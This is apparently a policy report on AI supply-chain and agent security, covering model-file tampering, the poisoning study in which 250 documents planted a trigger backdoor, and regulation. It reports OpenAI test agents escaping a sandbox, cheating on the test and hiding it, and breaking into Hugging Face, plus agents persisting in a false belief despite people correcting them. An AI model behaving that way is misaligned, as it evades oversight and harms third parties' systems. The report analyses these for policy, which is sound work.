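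Users can guard against altered copies by checking a file's hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code changes too and no longer matches the one the developer published. The check fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the published code, and Hugging Face has suffered a breach. It also doesn't detect poisoned training data, because the developer's original already contains the damage. Users can't verify the dentist's model this way either, because fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose.

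### How many files are malicious

*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports the results of running a detection tool for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The tool found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The study's percentages imply a total of about 660,000 model files, so roughly one in 7,000 was malicious. Pickle and formats based on it accounted for more than 55 percent of all the models and 76 of the 91 malicious ones. The other 15 abused a feature of Keras, an AI library, that lets a model file include custom code, so abandoning pickle would not have stopped them.

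The figure of one in 7,000 is a share of files, so it does not give the chance that a given download is malicious. Most users choose well-known models, and the figure does not show how many people opened each file. It also depends on what counts as malicious. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) looks for models that perform dangerous operations, such as running system commands, without the user's knowledge. A security researcher's harmless demonstration might qualify. Conversely, a tool that looks for malicious code will miss a backdoor in the weights.

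The danger from hidden commands has probably fallen since 2024, because of two changes that did not need a regulator. Hugging Face scans new files and flags unsafe uses of pickle. PyTorch, the library behind most of the pickle-based files in the study, changed its defaults in January 2025 so that loading weights no longer runs arbitrary instructions.

Wrong labels are far more common than malicious code, at least for datasets. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) and found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information more than 70 percent of the time and had error rates above 50 percent. Most of this is presumably carelessness, but if a fine-tuner gets the licence wrong, there is little reason to trust the same page about which model they started from or what data they added.

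### The 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

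Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

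The table compares those 250 documents with what an attacker would need to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, a share used in earlier research. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

| Model size | Standard training text | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
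| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

In the experiment, poisoning the largest model took the same number of documents as poisoning the smallest, whereas the old assumption implied it would take about 22 times as many. Souly and colleagues infer that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger models are trained on more web pages, which gives an attacker more places to plant documents. They cite research that found an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5 percent of the text developers take from Wikipedia.

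Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. The attack's success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned model still refused, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model trained only on clean data. So a stranger who fine-tunes a model could hide a backdoor in it without making it look any worse.

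The study did not show that anyone can poison a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. Developers train a model further to be helpful and safe after the first stage of training, and the team did not test whether the backdoors would survive this. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The team also inserted the poisoned documents directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Making a model produce gibberish is only a nuisance, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach it something more complicated, such as inserting a security flaw when writing code for a particular company.

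The largest model in the study is also far smaller than today's leading ones. The number that stayed constant over a twentyfold range of sizes may well hold for larger models, but that is an extrapolation. The study is good evidence that size alone does not protect a model, but weak evidence about how likely a successful attack is.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on their models the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

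This kind of documentation would help the dentist's software firm learn what the original model was for, but it would seldom expose tampering. A public summary lists the main sources of training data, so 250 documents among hundreds of millions would not appear in it.

The duties are also lightest for models that pass through the most hands. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other firms, unless the model carries systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes a provider with duties of his own only if he uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which hardly any hobbyist will do. Both exceptions are reasonable, since volunteers would otherwise stop publishing, but together they leave the stranger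 in the dentist's supply chain with no duty under these rules.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security more directly. It applies to "products with digital elements", which The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) illustrates with baby monitors, smartwatches and apps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

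| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of it | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | One month after the fuller notification |

These deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so a firm that doesn't know its dictation program has a backdoor doesn't have to report it.

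The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to check the components they build into their products, including free ones, and list at least the main components. This puts responsibility on the software firm, which chose the stranger's model and can refuse to use it. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt. Foundations and other bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties. ENISA explains that stewards must report exploited flaws and severe incidents only to the extent that they take part in development.

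The Act is less clear about models themselves. It defines software as computer code, which describes a file with hidden commands better than a plain list of numbers, so lawyers could dispute whether weights alone count. Under the Act's preamble, merely hosting software on an open site does not count as putting it on the market. A hosting site may therefore have few duties under the Act, even though it is the one place where a check would protect thousands of users at once.

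### Lists of ingredients

Governments have also worked on inventories of AI systems' components. A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components, which security teams use to find every product affected by a newly discovered flaw. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what a list for AI should contain.

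*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes what the list contains. Some entries are familiar from ordinary software, such as hashes, licences and the other components a program depends on, while new ones include which models a model was derived from, where its data came from and what protects it against attack. With such a list, the dentist's software firm could check within minutes whether its product contained a model newly exposed as malicious.

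The guidance is voluntary (TechInformed, *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*), and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects to revise it as the technology changes (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). In July, CISA and its partners also updated their *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software in general.

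An inventory is only as accurate as the information people enter. If a fine-tuner names the wrong original model, every inventory further down the supply chain will repeat the mistake alongside a correct hash. Coding agents may also make inventories less complete. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) argues that these agents routinely bring in components that are never listed.

### Bans on DeepSeek

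Governments have imposed firmer rules on one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, whose open models are popular and mostly free. In February 2025 the governor of Virginia banned the company's applications from state devices and networks. Texas and New York also restricted their use, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that would extend to other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

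The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in an order it issued in summer 2026 and made public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that civilian federal agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, along with other companies' products built on its models. Agencies can ask for exceptions, for example to carry out critical work.

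The security case for the bans is good. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain data from companies, so a prompt typed by an American official could end up with Chinese intelligence. DHS also cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and Virginia had pointed to studies that found data being sent unencrypted.

The poisoning research adds another reason, though DHS did not rely on it. A developer could easily put a backdoor in its model, and a buyer who didn't know the trigger would have little chance of finding it. When a product is this hard to test, it makes sense to consider who made it and what pressure the maker's government could apply. Agencies also have plenty of other models to choose from, so they lose little by excluding one supplier.

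The argument about data is much weaker when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own computers, because the prompts need never leave the building. DHS warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a possibility rather than a finding. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models, and that the order names no other Chinese developer although American officials have similar worries about several others, including the makers of Kimi and Qwen.

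The bans also leave most tampering untouched. The table compares them with checking a file's hash against the developer's original.

| What an office uses | Does a ban on DeepSeek help? | Does checking the hash help? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app, which sends prompts to China | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek's unaltered weights, in an American company's product | Yes under the DHS order, probably not under Virginia's | No |
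| An American model that a stranger altered and uploaded under the developer's name | No | Yes |
| An American model whose training data someone poisoned | No | No |

Officials have understandable reasons to focus on nationality. A Chinese company is easy to name, and voters already know about the rivalry between the United States and China. The law also encourages this focus. DHS acted under a 2018 law that created a council to judge whether particular suppliers or products threaten national security, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The council can recommend excluding DeepSeek, but not "models that a stranger has altered", because that category is not a supplier.

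American suppliers can also be labeled supply-chain risks. According to *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, a note by the law firm Polsinelli, the US government gave Anthropic that label in a dispute over military uses and began a six-month phase-out of its models.

The DHS order also depends on knowledge that agencies may not have. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that products other companies have built on DeepSeek's models are hard to track. An agency can find an app by name and delete it. To find a DeepSeek model inside a contractor's search tool, it has to ask the contractor, who may have bought the tool from someone else. The AI inventories would show which tools use DeepSeek's models, but they are voluntary.

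### How strong the case for neglect is

A single successful attack could harm many users at once, as with the shared coding tools discussed earlier, because hosting sites hold millions of models and any popular one may end up in many products. There is little evidence of actual harm. The hosting-site studies counted dangerous files rather than victims, and the poisoning study took place in a laboratory. But an undiscovered backdoor would leave no record, so the lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring.

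Public bodies have given the subject some attention. Security weaknesses are the risk that American federal documents mention most, and the EU has passed a law that will make manufacturers responsible for the components in their products. The argument that hidden commands in model files are neglected is weak, because hosting sites and programmers already have easy defences and have been adopting them.

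Poisoned training data could cause greater losses, but regulation probably could not do much about it yet. The problem resembles domain A in the earlier example, where each unit of effort removed little harm. A law could require developers to remove backdoors, but nobody has a reliable way to find them. Public money would probably achieve more if spent on detection research, which every developer could use but none has a strong reason to fund alone.

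The case is stronger for the origins of fine-tuned models. The AI Act imposes few duties here, voluntary inventories depend on careless labels, and the person who could introduce a fault may be anonymous. The software firm has some reason to be careful, but it can't easily check what it was told, and the dentist's patients bear part of the harm if it guesses wrong. Governments could start by requiring their own suppliers to list which models their products contain and where they got them. That would cost far less than regulating every upload, and without such lists DHS can't tell whether agencies have fully complied with its order on DeepSeek.

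## Orchestration tooling

A model that nobody has tampered with can still cause damage if something goes wrong in the frameworks, protocols, connectors or gateways that carry out its instructions. Several companies and volunteers may have written these parts.

### From a request to a payment

In a hypothetical case, a property manager tells her AI assistant that a tap in flat 12 is leaking and asks it to book a plumber and pay the call-out fee.

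1. The framework sends the model her request, along with a list of the available tools and what each one does. The model replies with text that names the booking tool and gives the address, the problem and the preferred time.
2. The framework checks that the reply has the necessary details and passes it to the connector for the plumbing firm's booking system.
3. The connector rewrites the request in the format that system expects and sends it through the gateway. The gateway checks that the assistant may make bookings, logs the request and adds an access token, a digital pass that lets one program use another without a password. The model never sees the token.
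4. The booking system returns a time and a fee, which the connector passes back to the framework.
5. The framework hands the booking to a second agent, which does the accounts. This agent reads the fee and pays it through another connector.

The accounts agent has only the information that the other parts pass on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a travel assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without giving the departure airport or the class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The study recommends that agents exchange forms with fixed fields, so that a blank field makes the receiving agent stop and ask.

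A form doesn't help if two programs read the same field differently. Say the plumbing firm's system gives the fee in cents, as 9500, and the connector passes on the number without the unit. The accounts agent then pays $9,500 for a $95 visit.

### Who should have caught it

At least four parties could have prevented that payment.

| Party | What it could have done | Why it might not have |
|---|---|---|
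| Model maker | Train the model to question an absurd fee | It can't see how each customer connects the model |
| Framework author | Reject any amount without a currency and unit | The framework carries many kinds of data, and most of it isn't money |
| Connector author | Convert cents to dollars | The author may be a volunteer who never tested a payment |
| Property manager | Cap payments or approve them herself | She bought the assistant to save herself this work |

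The connector's author made the clearest mistake, but the property manager could most easily have limited the damage, since a $500 cap would have stopped the payment even if nobody understood the fault. Her best hope of recovering the money is that the plumber returns it, because free software licences usually disclaim liability and her contract for the assistant may do the same.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, traces a harmful action back through the developer, operator, user, agent and its tools, and finds that no single one of them is obviously responsible. This is a problem for prevention as well as compensation, because each party may skip a check that it expects another to make.

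Better records would settle some disputes. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation logs its own agents' actions, and that investigators can't join these logs across companies without a shared way to identify agents and a record that no participant can secretly alter. Even a complete record may not establish who was at fault, because some harms come from several reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The $9,500 payment did have a decisive step, but only someone with access to both the connector and the booking system could explain it.

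### Why one fault can reach many companies

If 2,000 businesses use the same connector, all of them have the cents problem. If their software installs updates automatically, a new fault can reach most of them overnight. Reid and colleagues note that copies of an agent built from one specification have exactly the same flaws, while human employees tend to make different mistakes.

Gateways concentrate risk in another way. Suppose a company's 20 connectors each store their own access token, and each token has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year. The company should expect to lose 0.2 tokens a year, nearly always one at a time. If it moves all 20 to a gateway with a 0.5 percent chance of a breach, the expected loss halves to 0.1 tokens a year, but any breach exposes all 20 at once. The gateway is still probably the better choice for this company, but thousands of others may have chosen the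 same gateway, which matters to a regulator.

### Public incidents

Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved software of this kind.

| Date | Software | What happened | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Langflow, a framework for building agents | Attackers exploited a flaw | 466 copies reachable from the internet |
| June 2025 | Asana's connector for AI assistants | A fault could have shown one customer's data to another | About 1,000 customers |
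| August 2025 | Drift, an AI chat product that connects to customers' sales records | Thieves used stolen access tokens to copy the records | More than 700 organisations possibly affected |
| September 2025 | An unofficial connector for the email service Postmark | An update sent copies of users' emails to an outsider | Perhaps 300 organisations |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM, a free gateway | Attackers published two versions that stole credentials | "Thousands" of companies, according to one victim |

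These numbers measure different things, so they can't be added up. The security firm Censys counted the Langflow copies that attackers could reach, not the ones they broke into. Google's estimate for Drift covers organisations whose records the thieves may have taken. Koi Security, which found the Postmark imitation, saw about 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use. The estimate for LiteLLM comes from Mercor, a start-up that supplies experts to train AI models, which had a reason to stress that it was not the only victim. Nobody has published a total for the money or data lost in any of the five.

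None of these incidents required a model to make a mistake. Attackers have stolen tokens and tampered with software packages for years, and companies have long shown customers the wrong data by accident. AI matters mainly because it gives companies a reason to connect more systems and grant wider access between them. A law on model behaviour would not have covered any of the five incidents, but ordinary security rules could have helped with most of them.

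Reid and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, which arose between agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, running Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The episode took up more than eight hours of each agent's time, but no customer lost anything.

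### What companies keep to themselves

Five incidents and an experiment are little evidence about such widely used software. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote that there was little data on real failures of agent systems, and that organisations worried about their reputations rarely published them. They expected this to continue until a system failed spectacularly in public. Both studies come from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

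A year later, the institute found that data on failures was still scarce. It added in its 2026 study that incident databases miss the subtler failures that companies find and fix internally, and that these are often the most useful for other companies to know about.

The 2026 study also suggests a more reassuring reason for the small number of failures. The institute consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and found that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Coding agents were an exception, because some start helper agents for parts of a task. Customer-service systems sometimes pass a query between agents, but often only one agent is active at a time, and it receives the full context. The accounts agent in the plumbing example is therefore slightly ahead of common practice.

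This evidence comes from a small group of firms in mid-2026, and practices are changing quickly. But it means that the lack of reported failures should be interpreted differently for linked agents than for connectors and gateways. Linked agents may have few failures because few such systems exist. Connectors and gateways are already widely used, so the lack of reported failures is less reassuring for them.

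### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

Specialist agencies have given the subject some attention. On 17 February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme on AI agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the programme into three parts: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned listening sessions from April on what was holding back adoption.

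Besides safety, the programme's announcement promises wider adoption and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims can support each other, since buyers prefer secure products. They can also conflict, because a common protocol makes it easier to spread flaws widely as well as to fix them.

More detailed work followed on NIST's website, where *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. Agent identity bears directly on the incidents above. If each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, a thief who steals one agent's token gains less access, and investigators can see which agent did what. In September, NIST (2026) also published final guidance on keeping access tokens from attackers. The guidance is general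 online security advice, but it covers the kind of theft that Drift's customers suffered.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. Its definition of an agent system includes software that coordinates several sub-agents.

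But the guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, and that breaks the operator's limits or security measures. If an agent leaked emails because an attacker had tampered with its connector, the leak would not count. The $9,500 payment probably would not count either, since the agent was doing its job with a bad number. The definition makes sense for studying agents that escape human control, but if companies used it to decide what to report, most of the incidents in the table would go unreported.

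Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance for ordinary companies. It launched a framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework asks organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users take responsibility (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, 2026). The government updated it in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

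The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Holding the deployer responsible works best when the deployer can limit the damage without understanding its cause. It gives the property manager a good reason to cap payments, but it does less to protect her from a connector that secretly copies her emails, because she has no practical way to notice the copying.

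This guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require a connector's author to get a security certificate before publishing. Chu proposes an inventory for agents that would list each connector's permissions and the date of its last security review, but counts the lack of a certification body among the unsolved problems. A certificate might also give false comfort. The Postmark imitation worked normally for 15 versions before the harmful update, so an inspector would have found nothing wrong with an early version. Certification would have to cover every update, which would be slow and expensive for volunteers.

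### Three explanations for the thin coverage

Legislators have paid the subject less attention, and only nine of the 684 federal documents counted earlier mention multi-agent risks. The obvious explanation is low salience, because voters who have never heard of a connector won't write to their representatives about one. The subject may also be too new, or legislators may lack an established legal template to adapt, such as a licence, a recall or a warning label.

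Some evidence suggests that few documents cover the risks of linking agents because the practice is new. Chu notes that NIST's general framework for AI risk, like the EU's AI Act, was complete before agents with memory and tools became widespread. The Model Context Protocol, now the most common format for connecting models to tools, dates only from November 2024. If few companies link agents even now, it is not surprising that only nine documents address the risks.

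But novelty can't be the whole explanation. Agents were already in wide use when the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, yet legislators added a ban on sexual deepfakes and no duties specific to agents.

Legislators lack a template for regulating connectors partly because connectors have low salience. New York and California had to write their own rules for companion chatbots, which other states then copied. If connectors had frightened as many parents, someone would probably have written a template for them too. It would have been harder to write, because a chatbot law can bind the company whose name is on the product, while legislators regulating connectors must choose among the model maker, the framework's volunteers, the connector's developer and the business that uses all three.

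Better evidence could separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If salience is the cause | If novelty is the cause | If the missing template is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents counted by month | They jump after a publicised incident | They rise steadily as use grows | They become more common but seldom impose duties |
| Unpublished drafts and committee notes | Hardly anyone raised the subject | Staff raised it only recently | Staff raised it and couldn't agree whom to bind |
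| Which governments act first | Those whose voters saw a scandal | Those whose companies adopted agents early | Those with a law they can adapt |

The drafts would be most useful, because they would show what officials considered and rejected. The comparison between governments may soon be possible. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act includes a duty to check components, which starts in December 2027 and provides a template for at least some connectors. If European regulators then act on connectors without a scandal and American legislators do not, the template explanation will look much stronger.

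For now, it seems that low salience best explains the lack of binding rules on connectors and gateways, and that novelty best explains the lack of rules on linked agents. Specialists at NIST and in Singapore have still published guidance, which they can do without voter demand.

### Whether public effort would help

The case that regulators have neglected orchestration tooling is strongest for widely shared connectors and gateways. One compromised product can expose hundreds or thousands of organisations, although nobody knows how much the organisations affected so far have lost. The AI-specific measures are voluntary, and the AI Act exempts many suppliers of free components from the duty to help the companies that build on them.

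General law and private effort already provide considerable protection. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the Langflow flaw as one that attackers were exploiting, federal civilian agencies had three weeks to fix it, under a rule that isn't specific to AI. Asana took its faulty connector offline for nearly two weeks, and the site that distributed LiteLLM removed the harmful versions the same day. Companies that sell connectors have more reason to fix them than volunteers who give them away, because the companies could lose customers.

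The remaining gap looks small enough to close at a reasonable cost. Much of the damage depends on how much access a stolen token gives and how quickly other users hear about a bad update. Governments could require their own suppliers to limit permissions and report incidents promptly, without deciding who is to blame for every fault. Requiring certification for every connector would cost far more and would burden volunteers most.

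The case that regulators neglect linked agents today is weak. Few companies use them, the best-documented failure wasted some computing time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to test such systems before they go into use. Research is still worth funding now. Reid and colleagues argue that shared identity systems and emergency stops will be much cheaper to build before large numbers of agents depend on one another. No company can build them alone, and no standards body has yet brought the operators together to agree on how an emergency stop would work across their platforms.

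## What the Hugging Face breach changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Until then, mostly specialists at bodies like NIST had worked on rules for agents. Ten weeks after OpenAI admitted the agents were its own, members of Congress had proposed several bills on agents, and a Senate subcommittee had opened an inquiry and held a hearing. Political scientists have long studied how a single event can push lawmakers to act on an issue, and their work helps judge whether Congress was responding to the risk or only to the news.

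### How an event opens an agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in the late 1970s about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent processes: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop and promote proposals, and elections and shifts in public mood change what is politically possible. A proposal has its best chance when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly because people feel they have dealt with the problem or give up on it, so the proposals that benefit are often ones that somebody had already written, sometimes for another purpose.

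Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open some of these windows. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Because everyone learns of it together, industry and officials have little chance to settle the matter quietly. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland also found that an event has more effect when an organised group is ready to use it.

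Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy tends to change abruptly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and later work, they argued that a legislature can handle only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to small groups of specialists. Warnings pile up without effect until something forces a subject onto the agenda, and then the legislature may do too much at once. Government budgets fit this pattern. Most yearly changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and fewer are moderate than a bell curve would predict.

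Congress has become less able to handle many subjects at once. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, writes that committees have just over half as many staff as they did at their peak in the early 1990s. She blames the shortage for investigations that consist of a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media.

A sudden jump in effort can be a correction rather than an overreaction, though. Suppose a danger grows by one unit a year and public effort should grow at the same rate. If Congress acts only when effort has fallen five units behind, it does nothing for four years and adds five units in the fifth. That jump could look like panic to someone who saw only the fifth year, but it just brings effort level with the danger. If Congress added eight units instead, it would overreact by three. Telling the two cases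 apart requires an estimate of the danger as well as a count of bills.

### From Claude Mythos to the breach

Governments were already worried about AI and cybersecurity before July. That spring, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had shown that it could find thousands of flaws in software the internet depends on. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order led to a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

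In early June, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a panel at a conference in Dublin discussed which "shock event" might push governments to regulate AI. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the panel focused on AI-enabled cyber incidents, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure. The moderator, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event does not always produce the new rules, because timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

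Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its live systems. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment used to test cybersecurity skills. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had been trying to cheat on the test and hide it, and Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) gives the total number of agents as "tens of thousands" but agrees on the other two figures.

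The breach fits most of Birkland's definition, but the public learned of it in stages. People at first believed one or two agents were responsible. The figure of 700 came out only on 26 August, when METR and OpenAI published separate reports, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) recounts. OpenAI was under scrutiny but held most of the evidence, so it had a good deal of control over what officials knew and when, which an oil company doesn't have when a slick reaches a beach.

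### Ten weeks in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on AI agents on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. The AI AGENT Act would let people use an agent to shop or manage accounts for them on major online platforms, and would require the agent to act in its user's interest. Warner had published a draft on 29 June, more than two weeks before anyone outside the companies had heard of the breach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he cited the breach in presenting his bills, but his office's press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), doesn't mention Hugging Face. It presents the bill as part of a package that also covers data centres, job losses and sexual deepfakes. This is close to what Kingdon described, in which a finished proposal is attached to a new problem.

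Also in July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that it considers too dangerous. In August, more than 50 public interest groups urged Congress to investigate the breach.

On 3 September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give NIST a year to write standards for how organisations that use agents should evaluate them, keep an inventory of them and log their actions in a way that nobody can secretly alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Several security companies support the bill, and some of them would presumably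 sell the products needed to comply.

On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an inquiry by the subcommittee he chairs. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he asked 16 questions and called the company's handling of the test "reckless" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). He also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated the breach extensively and published a detailed report, and that it was strengthening its security.

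By then Congress was about to leave for the election campaign. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window to act before the election was "essentially shut". On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

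The same day, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer access law. The group did not seek damages but asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Altman declined to appear. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing law on negligence, product liability and unfair practices might cover an incident like this one, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain serious harms even if nobody can show that it was careless. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an AI-assisted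 attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

### What had passed by December

Congress appears to have passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The two chambers had dozens of AI bills by mid-September, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes had moved faster because its supporters could attach it to a bill with a deadline. Warner had no such bill to use, and one objection stopped him.

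Other public bodies did more. The Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, and three agencies published the voluntary agent-testing practices described earlier. California's governor signed two laws in September, one on independent bodies to assess new frontier models (the most capable ones) and one on a register of AI auditors. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) gives their deadlines as January 2028 and January 2029. The governor also signed 13 bills on children's online safety that month, so the state was still legislating for children despite the concern about agents.

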